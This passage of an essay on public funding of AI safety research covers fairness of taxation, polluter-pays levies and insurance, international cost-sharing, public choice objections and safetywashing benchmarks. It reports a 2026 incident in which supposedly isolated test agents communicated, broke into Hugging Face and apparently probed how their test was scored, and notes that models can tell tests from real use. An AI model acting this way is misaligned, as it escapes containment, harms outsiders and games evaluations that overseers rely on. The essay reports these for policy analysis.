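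Some AI safety research could be justified in a similar way, by the ordinary accidents and crimes it would prevent. If cyberattacks that use AI cost a country $20 billion a year, research that prevented 5% of the damage would save $1 billion a year, and investigators could check that estimate against insurance claims and incident reports. Any reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be an additional benefit, and the case for funding would not depend on it. For research on dangers that have no smaller incidents to count, the step-by-step estimate would still be necessary.

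## Who may be made to pay?

Even when a research programme is worth more than it costs, some of the people made to pay for it may never have wanted it. A government could tax everybody, charge the companies that build AI systems, or press other countries to share the cost, and each option needs a separate justification.

### Benefits nobody asked for

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of 364 neighbours spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. One more resident has enjoyed listening but doesn't want to give up a day when his turn comes. Nozick thought the resident had no obligation to take his turn. In another example, someone thrusts a good book into a stranger's hand and then demands payment.

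In *Fallacies of the Public Goods Theory and the Production of Security*, the economist Hoppe objects to using economics to justify taxation. Economics may show that a good benefits people and that too little of it will exist unless everyone pays. But the conclusion that the state may force them to pay also requires a moral rule that permits force in such cases. Hoppe thinks this rule would let anyone attack anyone else at will. He is right that the argument needs a moral premise, but the premise could be much narrower, applying only to governments acting under law and only to important goods that people can't get in other ways.

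Hoppe also argues that the need for force proves that people value the good less than what they would have bought instead. This doesn't follow. In the radio station example, neither Bob nor Sally pays voluntarily, yet each would rather pay 75 for a station worth 100 than go without.

Hoppe's objection is stronger when applied to people who don't want the good at all. He mentions a man whose house is so heavily insured that he would have preferred the fire brigade to let it burn. In *The Limits of Government* (1991), David Schmidtz calls people who refuse to pay because they don't want the good "honest holdouts", to distinguish them from free-riders. The tax leaves honest holdouts worse off, so the argument that it benefits everyone who pays cannot justify charging them.

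Some people would be worse off, by their own estimates, if the government taxed them to fund AI safety research. Ruth, for example, would pay $10 to lower her risk of death by one in a million. She thinks AI has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing her, so removing that danger completely would be worth $1 to her. If the government taxes her $2 for safety research, she loses at least $1 by her own estimate. Martin thinks that safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. He regards the programme as a threat to his life and would pay to stop it, but the tax makes him fund it.

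### The reply from fair play

The best-known reply to Nozick is the principle of fairness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in 1955. Under this principle, people who accept restrictions in a joint enterprise have a right to expect the same from others who benefit. The principle is easy to apply to excludable goods. If four people dig a well, a fifth can decline both the work and the water, but if she takes the water, she owes a share of the work. Nobody can decline national defence. John Rawls limited the principle to people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits, which excludes most taxpayers.

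Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that Nozick's examples are persuasive only because the benefits are trivial. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, and one of them would rather carry on as usual. Klosko thinks he plainly has to serve, even though he never agreed to the scheme. In Klosko's view, people owe a share of the cost of a non-excludable good if three conditions hold:

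- The benefits to the community clearly outweigh the burdens.
- Everyone can be presumed to need the good for an acceptable life.
- The scheme divides its costs and benefits fairly.

Physical security is Klosko's main example of a good that everyone needs, and protection from a catastrophe or a major cyberattack is a form of physical security. Research is harder to include. *Political Obligations and Public Goods* (Taylor, 2021) lists scientific knowledge among the goods that strict versions of the principle don't cover. So anyone proposing to study how language models work would have to show a link to people's safety before relying on Klosko's argument.

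The first condition raises a problem for research that will probably fail. In 1836 the defenders of the Alamo faced a Mexican army they had almost no hope of defeating. Klosko thinks the defenders could not have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight, because "hopeless causes require volunteers". The same argument could be made against taxing people to fund research into controlling superhuman AI, though a far smaller chance of success could justify that burden, because a taxpayer risks a few dollars rather than their life.

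Klosko has another argument that doesn't require the research to be indispensable. He thinks that once a government provides security and other necessities, it may also charge for merely desirable things such as roads. To be excused from paying, a citizen would have to show that the whole package had become unfair or no longer benefited her. Ruth and Martin both depend on the police and the courts, so this argument applies to them. But they would also have to pay for a statue they dislike, which suggests that the argument explains why people should pay taxes better than it shows what the government should spend them on.

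### When a refusal should count

A person can refuse an excludable benefit by saying no. Klosko's *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* gives the example of Beth, who will die without a new kidney. A group of people who have promised to donate organs to one another offers her one, and she declines. If doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway, she owes the group nothing. But if she wants the kidney and knows that the doctors will ignore her refusal, she is only pretending to refuse, and she does owe something.

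A person who refuses a non-excludable good still receives it, so Klosko asks for more than a refusal. The person must sincerely not want the good and must have reasonable grounds. As a first check, she should be able to explain how she would manage without it. A man who says he doesn't need an army because he owns a pistol fails. A devout pacifist may pass, if he would accept the consequences of having no army. People can also talk themselves into believing they don't want a good because that belief is convenient.

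Ruth easily passes the first check, because if AI isn't dangerous, she can manage without protection from it. Whether she can be made to pay therefore depends on whether her belief is reasonable. Klosko's example of an unreasonable belief is the denial of human-caused climate change, which conflicts with overwhelming scientific opinion. Ruth's view is much easier to defend, because specialists disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. She would have more trouble denying that AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. The case for making her pay is therefore stronger for research on harms that have already happened.

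Martin also has reasonable grounds to object, at least to safety work that makes AI systems more capable. The principle of fair play can't oblige him to pay for such work if the work really makes him less safe, because it applies only to people who benefit. He has less reason to object to accident reporting or independent audits, so a government can reduce the conflict by funding those first.

The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly argues in *Public Goods and Government Action* (2015) that economics alone cannot settle when governments should supply public goods, because the decision also requires moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him among those who would base policy on what people would want if they were rational and well informed. On this view, Ruth's objection loses its force if she simply does not know the evidence. But if she has studied it and still thinks the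 danger negligible, the view gives no reason to override her. Martin's case is similar, but a record of what earlier safety research led to could help settle it.

For goods that justice doesn't require, Taylor would make each person's cost proportionate to her benefit. He counts what people give up as part of the cost. Suppose Joan and Roberta each pay 5 for public broadcasting and each get a benefit of 10. If Roberta could have spent her 5 on hiking equipment worth 20 to her, the equal charge is unfair to her, and she should pay less or nothing. By this standard, Ruth should pay well under $1 and Martin nothing. Taylor suggests exempting the few people who, on careful reflection, would prefer to do without such goods. But exempting everyone who claims to doubt the danger from AI would attract free-riders as well as sincere doubters.

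Ruth may still owe the tax as a matter of justice. Many people think that justice requires a state to protect its inhabitants, and Taylor accepts that people can be required to pay for such protection without getting a proportionate return, just as healthy people pay for others' medical treatment. If AI might kill millions of Ruth's fellow citizens, and the legislature has reasonably judged the danger to be greater than she thinks, she isn't entitled to withhold her share because she disagrees. This argument is less convincing to Martin, who thinks the programme endangers the people it is meant to protect. Wicksell's rule of near-unanimity would give people like him more protection, but only by letting a small minority block programmes that might save everyone else.

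### If developers create the danger

Unlike a natural hazard such as an asteroid, much of the risk from AI comes from companies that profit from building AI systems. The polluter-pays principle says that whoever causes pollution should bear the cost of preventing it and repairing the damage. By analogy, if a developer's product endangers outsiders, the developer should pay to make it safe, and using general taxes for that work subsidizes the developer.

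Suppose an AI system earns its developer 100 million a year and causes an average of 60 million a year in damage to other people. A safeguard costing 20 million a year would cut the damage to 10 million. If taxpayers buy the safeguard, the developer keeps its 100 million. If the developer has to pay for both the safeguard and the remaining damage, it keeps 70 million. Society as a whole gains 70 million either way, so the choice seems to affect only who gets the money.

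Suppose a second system is just as dangerous but earns only 15 million. If the safeguard is free and the developer doesn't have to pay for the damage, the developer will launch the system, even though society loses 20 + 10 − 15 = 15 million. A developer that had to pay both costs would not launch it. Subsidising safety can therefore encourage companies to build systems that do more harm than good.

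Calling safety a public good may obscure who creates the need for it. The protection is non-rival and non-excludable, but the need for it may come from a handful of companies. Blomquist and colleagues say that broad cooperation on safety must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states.

In July 2026, OpenAI's testing harmed an outsider when agents being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. If taxpayers paid for research on keeping agents isolated during tests, they would be paying to prevent a kind of accident that OpenAI's own testing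 caused.

There are several ways to charge developers instead, and they differ in when the money is due and what it rewards:

| Method | Who pays first | Effect on developers' care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | None directly | Subsidises dangerous projects |
| Flat levy | All developers | Little | Careful and careless developers pay the same |
| Risk-based fee | All developers, according to risk | Strong if the estimates are good | Nobody can measure the risk directly |
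| Compulsory insurance | All developers, through premiums | Strong if insurers inspect and price well | Insurers may cut prices to win business |
| Liability | The developer that did the damage, afterwards | Strong for damage it can afford | Fails for damage it can't pay for |

In each case, developers may pass some of the cost on to their customers. If a company recovered a $100 million annual levy from its 50 million subscribers, each would pay $2 a year. That still seems fairer than charging Ruth if she has no subscription.

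### Levies, insurance and lawsuits

A levy can pay for research without making developers more careful. Trout gives the example of the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover against accidents. The government based the fees on a plant's maximum power output, so the only way to reduce them was to build a smaller plant. Similarly, a developer could reduce its bill under Jones's proposed tax on AI chips by buying fewer chips, but not by using them more safely.

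Trout's own proposal, a fee on large training runs based on experts' estimates of the risk, is meant to avoid this. He describes it as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. If a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $5 million. But the incentive depends on accurate estimates, and a developer might find it cheaper to influence the experts than to reduce the danger.

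Trout also points out that taxpayers already provide a kind of free insurance. After a major disaster, a government can hardly refuse to help the victims, and it may rescue a company that the economy depends on. Companies that expect this have less reason to be careful. A compulsory fee would at least make them pay for the protection. This reasoning doesn't apply to human extinction, because no government could compensate anybody afterwards. In that case, the fee could only help by preventing the disaster.

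If insurance were compulsory, the insurer would compensate a victim such as Hugging Face and could then raise the developer's premium or refuse to renew its cover. Trout, who proposes such a requirement, would not let a developer meet it through an insurer that the developer alone owns. Such an insurer would have little reason to be strict with its owner, and a disaster could bankrupt both.

Liability leaves more of the decision to courts. A victim can normally recover its own losses, but a small accident may be a warning of a much larger one. If an attack by AI agents does $5 million of damage, and one in a thousand such attacks would do $50 billion, more than the developer could pay, the average unpaid damage is $50 million per attack. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for such risks, which would raise the bill here from $5 million to about $55 million.

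Trout objects that American courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so may be unconstitutional. He also doubts that courts could estimate the link between small accidents and catastrophes consistently, and thinks that developers might invest in lawyers instead of safety. He worries too that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find. That worry looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, but a jury couldn't tell from one accident whether the multiplier should be ten or a thousand.

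Some shared research would still need organising under any of these charges. The polluter-pays principle helps to decide who should fund it. The leading companies should usually pay for tests of their own products. Five developers could cover the American testing centre's $10 million budget for $2 million each.

General taxation is easier to defend where no one in the country who creates the risk can reasonably pay. A criminal who misuses an AI system shares responsibility with its developer, but may have no money. Some research deals with dangers that no existing product poses. Other threats come from developers abroad, whom a government can't easily tax. A country with no major developers of its own has hardly anyone to charge.

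### Why other countries underpay

Governments can free-ride just as individuals can. Each tends to count only its own residents' benefit from safety research, although people everywhere share in the results. Suppose that two programmes each cost 100 million and bring these benefits, in millions:

| Who benefits | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| One large country | 120 | 80 |
| One medium-sized country | 60 | 40 |
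| Sixty small countries together | 120 | 80 |
| World total | 300 | 200 |

The large country will pay for the first programme by itself, because its own benefit exceeds the cost by 20 million. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might act this way on AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They warn that great powers acting alone could intensify the race to build advanced AI, which would undo some of the benefit.

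Nobody will pay for the second programme alone, although it is worth twice its cost. Self-interest can therefore lead a large state to start funding programmes, but not to fund enough of them.

In this example, cost-sharing is also easier to agree when no country would fund the programme alone. If countries divided the cost of the first programme in proportion to benefit, the large one would pay 40 million and the medium-sized one 20 million. But the medium-sized country has no reason to agree, because it knows the large one will pay anyway. With the second programme, the large country can credibly refuse to go ahead alone. If it paid 65 million and the medium-sized country paid 35 million, they would gain 15 million and 5 million respectively, without any contribution from the sixty small countries.

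Letting the small countries free-ride may even be fair. Many are poor and have no part in building the most advanced systems. The polluter-pays principle, applied to states, would charge the countries that host and tax the leading developers. Blomquist and colleagues warn against letting safety requirements hold back development in poorer countries or entrench inequalities. A rich country that hosts no leading developer but would be just as badly hurt by a catastrophe has a weaker case for free-riding.

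Whether fair play applies between countries depends on which danger the research reduces. Klosko limits fair-play obligations to a scheme's direct beneficiaries, excluding neighbours who gain only from spillovers, such as people living next to a well-policed country. Canada's benefit from American research that protects the American power grid is largely a spillover, but Canadians benefit as directly as Americans do from research that lowers the risk of human extinction.

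No world government exists to collect the money, so any formula needs the consent of the states that would pay. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income and caps any member's share at 22%. No comparable formula exists for AI safety research. In 2024, the Venice scientists recommended international funds that would draw on governments, companies and philanthropists. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund the same year, but mainly to help poorer countries get access to AI. The closest existing program is the Alignment Project, which several governments support voluntarily.

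A group of paying countries could still put some pressure on the others. It can't withhold a lower risk of extinction from anyone, but it could reserve private test questions, shared computers and early warnings about dangerous models for members. This would work best on countries with their own AI industries, which have the most use for these benefits. But withholding warnings could backfire if a country that didn't receive one released a dangerous system.

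## How public funding goes wrong: public choice objections and replies

A government may be entitled to tax people for AI safety research and still spend the money badly. Public choice economists study voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists as people who pursue their own ends. They accept that markets fail, but they expect governments to fail too, and they have identified several ways this can happen.

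### Comparing real governments with real markets

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper explained why markets would supply too little research. In a 1969 reply, the economist Harold Demsetz conceded that an ideal government might improve on the market, but objected that Arrow had not shown that an actual one would (Econlib, *Harold Demsetz*). He used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one and calling the real one inefficient because it falls short (Conversable Economist, *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021).

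Suppose an ideal research fund would bring the public net benefits of 100 million a year, and private funding currently produces 40 million of that. The market falls short by 60 million. If a real government fund, with its paperwork and mistakes, would raise the total to 70 million, it is worth having. If it would drive away private donors and waste so much that the total fell to 30 million, the public would be better off without it, despite the market's shortfall.

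Critics of public funding make the same mistake when they compare a real government programme with a market in which generous donors always find the best projects.

Public funding lacks the information that prices provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a government using taxes to build a lighthouse would struggle to tell how much to spend on it each year, or whether to build a second one nearby. An AI safety institute has the same difficulty when it chooses between more testing and a new line of research. But philanthropists have it too, because protection from catastrophes has no market price.

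### Voters have little reason to check

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for citizens to know little about politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance. The American testing centre, CAISI, costs each resident about three cents a year. A resident who spent an evening studying its budget and eliminated all the waste would save at most three cents a year.

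Politicians can gain more from announcing a safety programme than from checking five years later whether it produced anything. Voters notice some kinds of waste themselves, because they drive over the potholes that the roads department failed to fill. They can't judge research meant to prevent a catastrophe this way, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether or not the research worked.

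Downs argued in 1960 that voters' ignorance tends to make democratic governments spend too little, because voters notice their taxes more readily than the remote benefits that the taxes pay for. Avoiding a disaster that might have happened in ten years' time is an especially remote benefit. Rational ignorance is a good reason to expect governments to choose projects carelessly, but it doesn't show whether total spending will be too high or too low.

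### Small groups with much to gain

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups often defeat large ones in politics, because lobbying is itself subject to free-riding. *Public Economy*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries Publishing, gives the example of a pollution tax in a town of 10,000 people. The tax would be worth $300 to each resident, or $3 million in total, and would cost each of the town's two factories $1 million. The town as a whole would gain, but the two owners can easily agree to fight the tax, while each resident may decide that $300 isn't worth the trouble of organising 10,000 people.

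Developers could use the same advantage to obtain money for safety work. Suppose that five of them ask for a $500 million subsidy, divided equally. Each would receive $100 million, which gives it a strong reason to lobby. If 150 million taxpayers share the cost, each pays about $3.33 and has little reason to object. Now suppose that the developers had already planned to spend $400 million on the same research. They can use the subsidy for that work and keep their own money, so the public gets only $100 million of extra research for $500 million. The danger is greatest for work that customers already want, such as monitoring AI agents.

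The most active lobby need not be the industry. In 2009 the United States put a tariff of 35% on tyres from China. American tyre companies did not favour it, because most of them imported Chinese tyres. The steelworkers' union lobbied for it after the industry had lost 5,000 jobs in five years. Drivers paid more for tyres as a result of the tariff. The groups that press for AI safety money may likewise include universities, research charities and auditing firms, all of which would receive some of it.

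Olson's argument also gives a reason to expect too little public money for some kinds of safety research. Almost everyone would benefit from tests that stop a dangerous model from reaching the market, but the costs of a delayed launch fall on a few companies, which have good reason to resist. Potential victims are as hard to organise as the residents of the town, and people not yet born can't lobby at all. So a government that responds to lobbying is likely to spend too much on research that developers find useful and too little on research that could embarrass them.

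Large groups do sometimes organise. Labour unions and community groups financed a $60 million campaign for the 2010 American health reform, which helped it pass despite business opposition. Campaign groups such as ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute try to do something similar for AI.

### Vote trading

Legislators can also trade votes by promising to support each other's projects. In Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyse this with an example Tullock had published in 1959. A hundred farmers who depend on local roads vote on each repair separately, and all share the cost.

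Suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and each repair costs 100, or 1 per farmer. A repair is worth 30 to each of the five farmers who use the road, or 150 in total, so it should go ahead. But the other 95 farmers gain nothing from it, so it loses by 95 votes to five, as does every other repair. If the farmers trade votes and repair all 20 roads, each pays 20 for something worth 30, so they all gain from projects that separate votes would have rejected.

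Now suppose that a repair is worth only 12 to each of the five farmers. It is worth 60 in total and costs 100, so none of the roads should be repaired. Yet the farmers on 11 roads have 55 votes between them and can pass all 11 repairs:

| Roads repaired | Each farmer on those roads | Each other farmer | All 100 farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | Gains 1 | Loses 11 | Lose 440 |
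| All 20 | Loses 8 | None left | Lose 800 |

The coalition of 55 is unlikely to last, because the 45 outsiders can tempt some of its members away with a better offer. Buchanan and Tullock expected overlapping bargains instead. Every farmer trades votes with a bare majority to get his own road repaired, and also has to pay for the repairs that others bargain for. All of them end up worse off than if they had repaired nothing, but a farmer who refused to trade would pay for everyone else's road and never get his own repaired.

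Buchanan and Tullock saw less of a problem where a service benefits everyone and general taxes pay for it, as with police protection. A lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit of that kind. But the jobs, buildings and computers that a research budget pays for are always in some legislator's district. Robert Byrd, a senator from West Virginia for half a century, brought the state so much federal money that a highway, a federal courthouse and the Green Bank Telescope there are named after him. The telescope is a serious scientific instrument, so local spending can still produce good research. But legislators might still agree to build five AI safety centres in five states when the country has enough specialists for one.

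Vote trading could also help AI safety research. If a few legislators care intensely about it and most are indifferent, the few can offer their votes on other matters in return for votes to fund it.

### The cost of competing for grants

Tullock pointed out in 1967 that people use up time and money trying to get favours from government. This effort is a loss to society even when the favour only moves money from one person to another. Anne Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in 1974. She estimated that all such favours in India, the largest part of them import licences, were worth about 7% of national income in 1964, and argued that people competing for them could use up resources of similar value.

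Tullock later modelled the competition as a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning equals her share of everyone's spending. If *n* identical contestants compete for a prize worth *V*, each keeps spending until another dollar would raise her expected winnings by only a dollar. That happens when she has spent

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Two research teams competing for 10 million would therefore spend 2.5 million each, or half the prize in total. Ten teams would spend 0.9 million each, or 9 million in total, which would use up nearly all of the benefit.

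Real grant competitions are less wasteful than this, because reviewers are supposed to judge proposals on merit rather than on how much applicants spent preparing them, and writing a proposal can improve the research. Even so, Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian health researchers spent 550 working years preparing about 3,700 applications to a single funder in 2012. Roughly four in five of the applications failed. Losing this much research time would matter more in AI safety if skilled researchers are scarcer than money.

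### Agencies that want to grow

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in 1971 that officials try to increase their budgets because a bigger agency brings them more staff, pay and prestige. In his model, they can succeed because they know what their services cost and the legislature does not.

Suppose an institute can run safety tests for 25 million each. The first is worth 50 million to the public, the second 40 million, and each further test 10 million less than the one before. Three tests are best, because a fourth would cost 25 million and be worth only 20 million. Those three cost 75 million and are worth 120 million, so the public gains 45 million. But the institute's director can offer the legislature a choice between five tests for 125 million and no tests. Five tests are worth 150 million, so the legislature does better to accept, even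 though the public then gains only 25 million.

This result holds only if the legislature can't find out what three tests would cost and ask for those instead. In practice, legislators can order audits, question officials and cut budgets. CAISI's budget stayed flat for three years, so its officials don't have the power that officials have in Niskanen's model. The British institute has grown much faster, but growth alone can't show whether its budget is too large.

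A subtler problem in AI safety is that an agency's estimate of the danger affects its own budget. An institute that reports alarming results strengthens its case for more money, and outsiders may lack the access needed to check them. The institute also has reasons to go easy on developers, because it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models and its staff may hope to work for them later. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains this kind of influence over the officials who oversee it. The two pressures push in opposite directions, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

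### Relabelling ordinary research as safety research

Applicants for safety grants don't need to lobby anyone if they can describe their existing work in the funder's terms. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of three ways capability research comes to count as safety research. The other two are companies' public relations and the habit of treating whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety work.

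They tested how easily this could happen by checking whether AI systems score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best separates the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A higher score represents a safer result on every benchmark.

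| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
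| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability more strongly than tests of general ability did with one another, which was about 0.68 on average. A laboratory could raise its scores on such benchmarks by training a larger model and then report the result as progress on safety. For example, Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported a high score on part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only as a comparison.

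In the results at the bottom of the table, more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. These results are more worrying for safety than the others, but more useful to a funder. Making a model more capable would not by itself improve these scores, so progress on them is more likely to come from real safety work.

A high correlation does not prove that the research behind a benchmark is worthless. The correlation is calculated across different models, and a good safety method might still improve one model's score without making that model more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could deal with this by testing the same model before and after applying a method, but they doubt that researchers would keep following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers helped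 create several of the benchmarks that came out well, including WMDP. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also led the work on ETHICS, which came out badly.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed as developers adopted new training methods. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model might therefore behave better in a test than with real users, so its score could also mislead a funder even if the benchmark is unrelated to general capability.

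Ren and colleagues show that many of the usual measures of success would fail to expose grant applicants who relabel their work, though they did not measure how many applicants do this. Philanthropists supplied much of the money for independent safety research in 2024, so they could have been misled in the same way. A government may be easier to mislead if its officials know less about the field, but it can hire specialists to review applications.

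### When an agency's mission changes

A public programme can also change direction after it is funded. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against foreign rules that would burden American companies.

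The new names suggest a bigger change than took place in some of the work. The British institute launched the Alignment Project five months after dropping "safety" from its title, and alignment research fits the old name better than the new one. But people who had supported the institute for its interest in bias lost most of what they had been promised. In the United States, the 2026 decision to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments mattered more than the new name.

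A change of priorities after an election isn't necessarily a failure, because voters may have wanted it, and an agency that no politician could redirect would raise worse problems. The harm falls on research that takes many years. Suppose a project needs 12 years to produce anything useful, and each of the three elections in that time has a 30% chance of ending it. Its chance of surviving is 0.7³, or about 34%, so its expected benefit is about a third of what it would be with secure funding. A legislature can reduce this risk by committing money for several years at a time, but this makes it harder to stop a project that is going badly.

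### Political competition and private failure

Donald Wittman challenged the whole approach in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989). He argued that theories of government failure usually assume voters are very easily fooled, politicians face little competition, or political bargains are extremely hard to make. An economist who assumed the same about shoppers and companies would conclude that markets fail badly too.

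In Wittman's view, voters don't need to read budgets, because politicians have a reason to inform them. If a government gives $500 million to companies for research they had already planned, an opposition candidate can say so in one sentence and win votes by promising to stop it. Voters can also rely on parties with a reputation to protect, and discount the claims of lobbyists who obviously want money.

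Mistakes by uninformed voters may also cancel out. If 90 voters in 100 choose at random, they split roughly evenly, and the ten informed voters decide the result. Bryan Caplan, a critic of democratic decision-making cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that voters often make the same mistake. If most of the 90 are wrong in the same direction, they outvote the ten informed voters.

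Wittman's argument works best where a rival can point to a visible failure. An opposition politician can easily attack a safety institute for an expensive building or a contracting scandal, but not for choosing a weak research method. Political competition is therefore more likely to limit obvious subsidies to companies than to improve the choice of research projects. It may even encourage officials to avoid risky projects, whose failures are easy to ridicule.

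Demsetz's comparison also requires examining how private funders fail. The FTX Future Fund committed more than $100 million in 2022, much of it to reducing catastrophic risks. It collapsed that November with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed it, and many people counting on its grants had to seek money elsewhere. If the advisers to AI safety's few large donors wrongly dismiss a line of research, its supporters may have nowhere else to apply, and voters cannot remove those advisers.

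Having both kinds of funder would offer some protection against good projects going unfunded, provided that the funders make different mistakes. Suppose that a philanthropic fund and a government fund each overlook 30% of the projects worth supporting. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only 9% of those projects. If both follow the advice of the same small group of experts, they will overlook much the same projects, and the public fund will add money but little variety in what gets funded.

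### What public research has achieved

The best evidence on whether government can fund research well comes from studies of what earlier programmes produced. The effect of funding is hard to measure, because governments tend to give more money to promising fields. If a well-funded field produces more discoveries, the money may have caused them, or they may have been coming anyway.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this problem by using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH's rigid peer review rules sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. The researchers traced the effect of these differences on later patents and estimated that an extra $10 million in grants led to a net increase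 of 2.3 patents held by private companies. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives a figure of 3.1 patents within the research area that received the money.

Governments can apparently help generate private-sector patents without choosing projects for their immediate usefulness. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study by Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, who found that basic and applied grants did not differ significantly in how often they helped to generate patents.

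In a 2023 working paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated how federal research spending affects productivity across the American economy. They identified changes in the research budgets of five large federal agencies since the Second World War that were not responses to the state of the economy, then tracked productivity over the following years. They found that increases in non-defence research raised productivity in the long run, with an estimated return of 150% to 300%, and concluded that the government had been spending far too little on such research. Estimates like these require strong assumptions, because the benefits take years to appear and many other things affect productivity in the meantime.

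Terence Kealey, a biochemist and critic of public science funding, draws the opposite conclusion. In an interview with Human Progress, *Terence Kealey Research and Development*, he says that continental Europe has always believed in government funding for science. He has long argued that Britain led the Industrial Revolution even though it left science mostly to private money, and that public grants displace research that companies and donors would have paid for. He also cites a 2003 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which linked economic growth to research by businesses but found no clear link to public research.

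Kealey's history shows that a country can grow rich without large science budgets, but it doesn't rule out that the country would have grown faster with them. The OECD comparison is also weak evidence, because countries with more public research differ in many other ways. The NIH study is better designed to separate cause from coincidence. It found that companies ended up with more patents, which counts against complete displacement, because this should not have happened if public grants had merely replaced private research. But the study covers only one field and one agency, so Kealey could be right about others.

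These results apply only partly to AI safety. They show that officials and expert reviewers can run a research programme that produces useful knowledge, despite the incentives that public choice economists describe. But the NIH has had decades to build its review system and draws on a very large number of medical researchers. An AI safety fund has to find reviewers in a small field where many of the experts know one another, work for AI developers or have applied for grants themselves.

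The outcomes are different too. A patent is a sign that a company expects to make money from an idea, whereas the strongest case for public money in AI safety concerns research that nobody can sell. Productivity is no better a measure, because it doesn't rise when research prevents a disaster. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no comparable productivity gain from defence research, but that research may still have made the country safer.

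A government could gather more direct evidence from its own AI safety grants. If a fund such as the Alignment Project has 40 borderline proposals and enough money for 20, it could choose among them by lot. Several years later, independent reviewers could compare the two groups to find out how much the money had added, including how many of the rejected teams did the work anyway with other funding.

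## A test that does not let through merely popular projects

The share of people willing to pay for something does not show whether a market could supply it or whether it is worth its cost, so it is a poor test of a public good. If a public good were anything that most people would pay for, the definition would include bread, because nearly everybody pays for it, and would exclude national defence in a country where 51% of people were pacifists, although the army would protect all of them.

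### Two ways to repair the definition

One fix is to keep the economists' definition of a public good as non-rival and non-excludable, and judge value separately. The other is to include value in the definition, so a public good must also be worth more to people in total than it costs.

Including value in the definition of a public good brings the term closer to ordinary speech. Smog is non-rival and non-excludable, but nobody would call it a good, and economists call it a "public bad". Including value also guards against the common mistake of assuming that the government should pay for anything called a public good. An official who hears that a statue is a public good may conclude that the government should fund it, and that conclusion would be safer if the term already implied that the statue was worth its cost.

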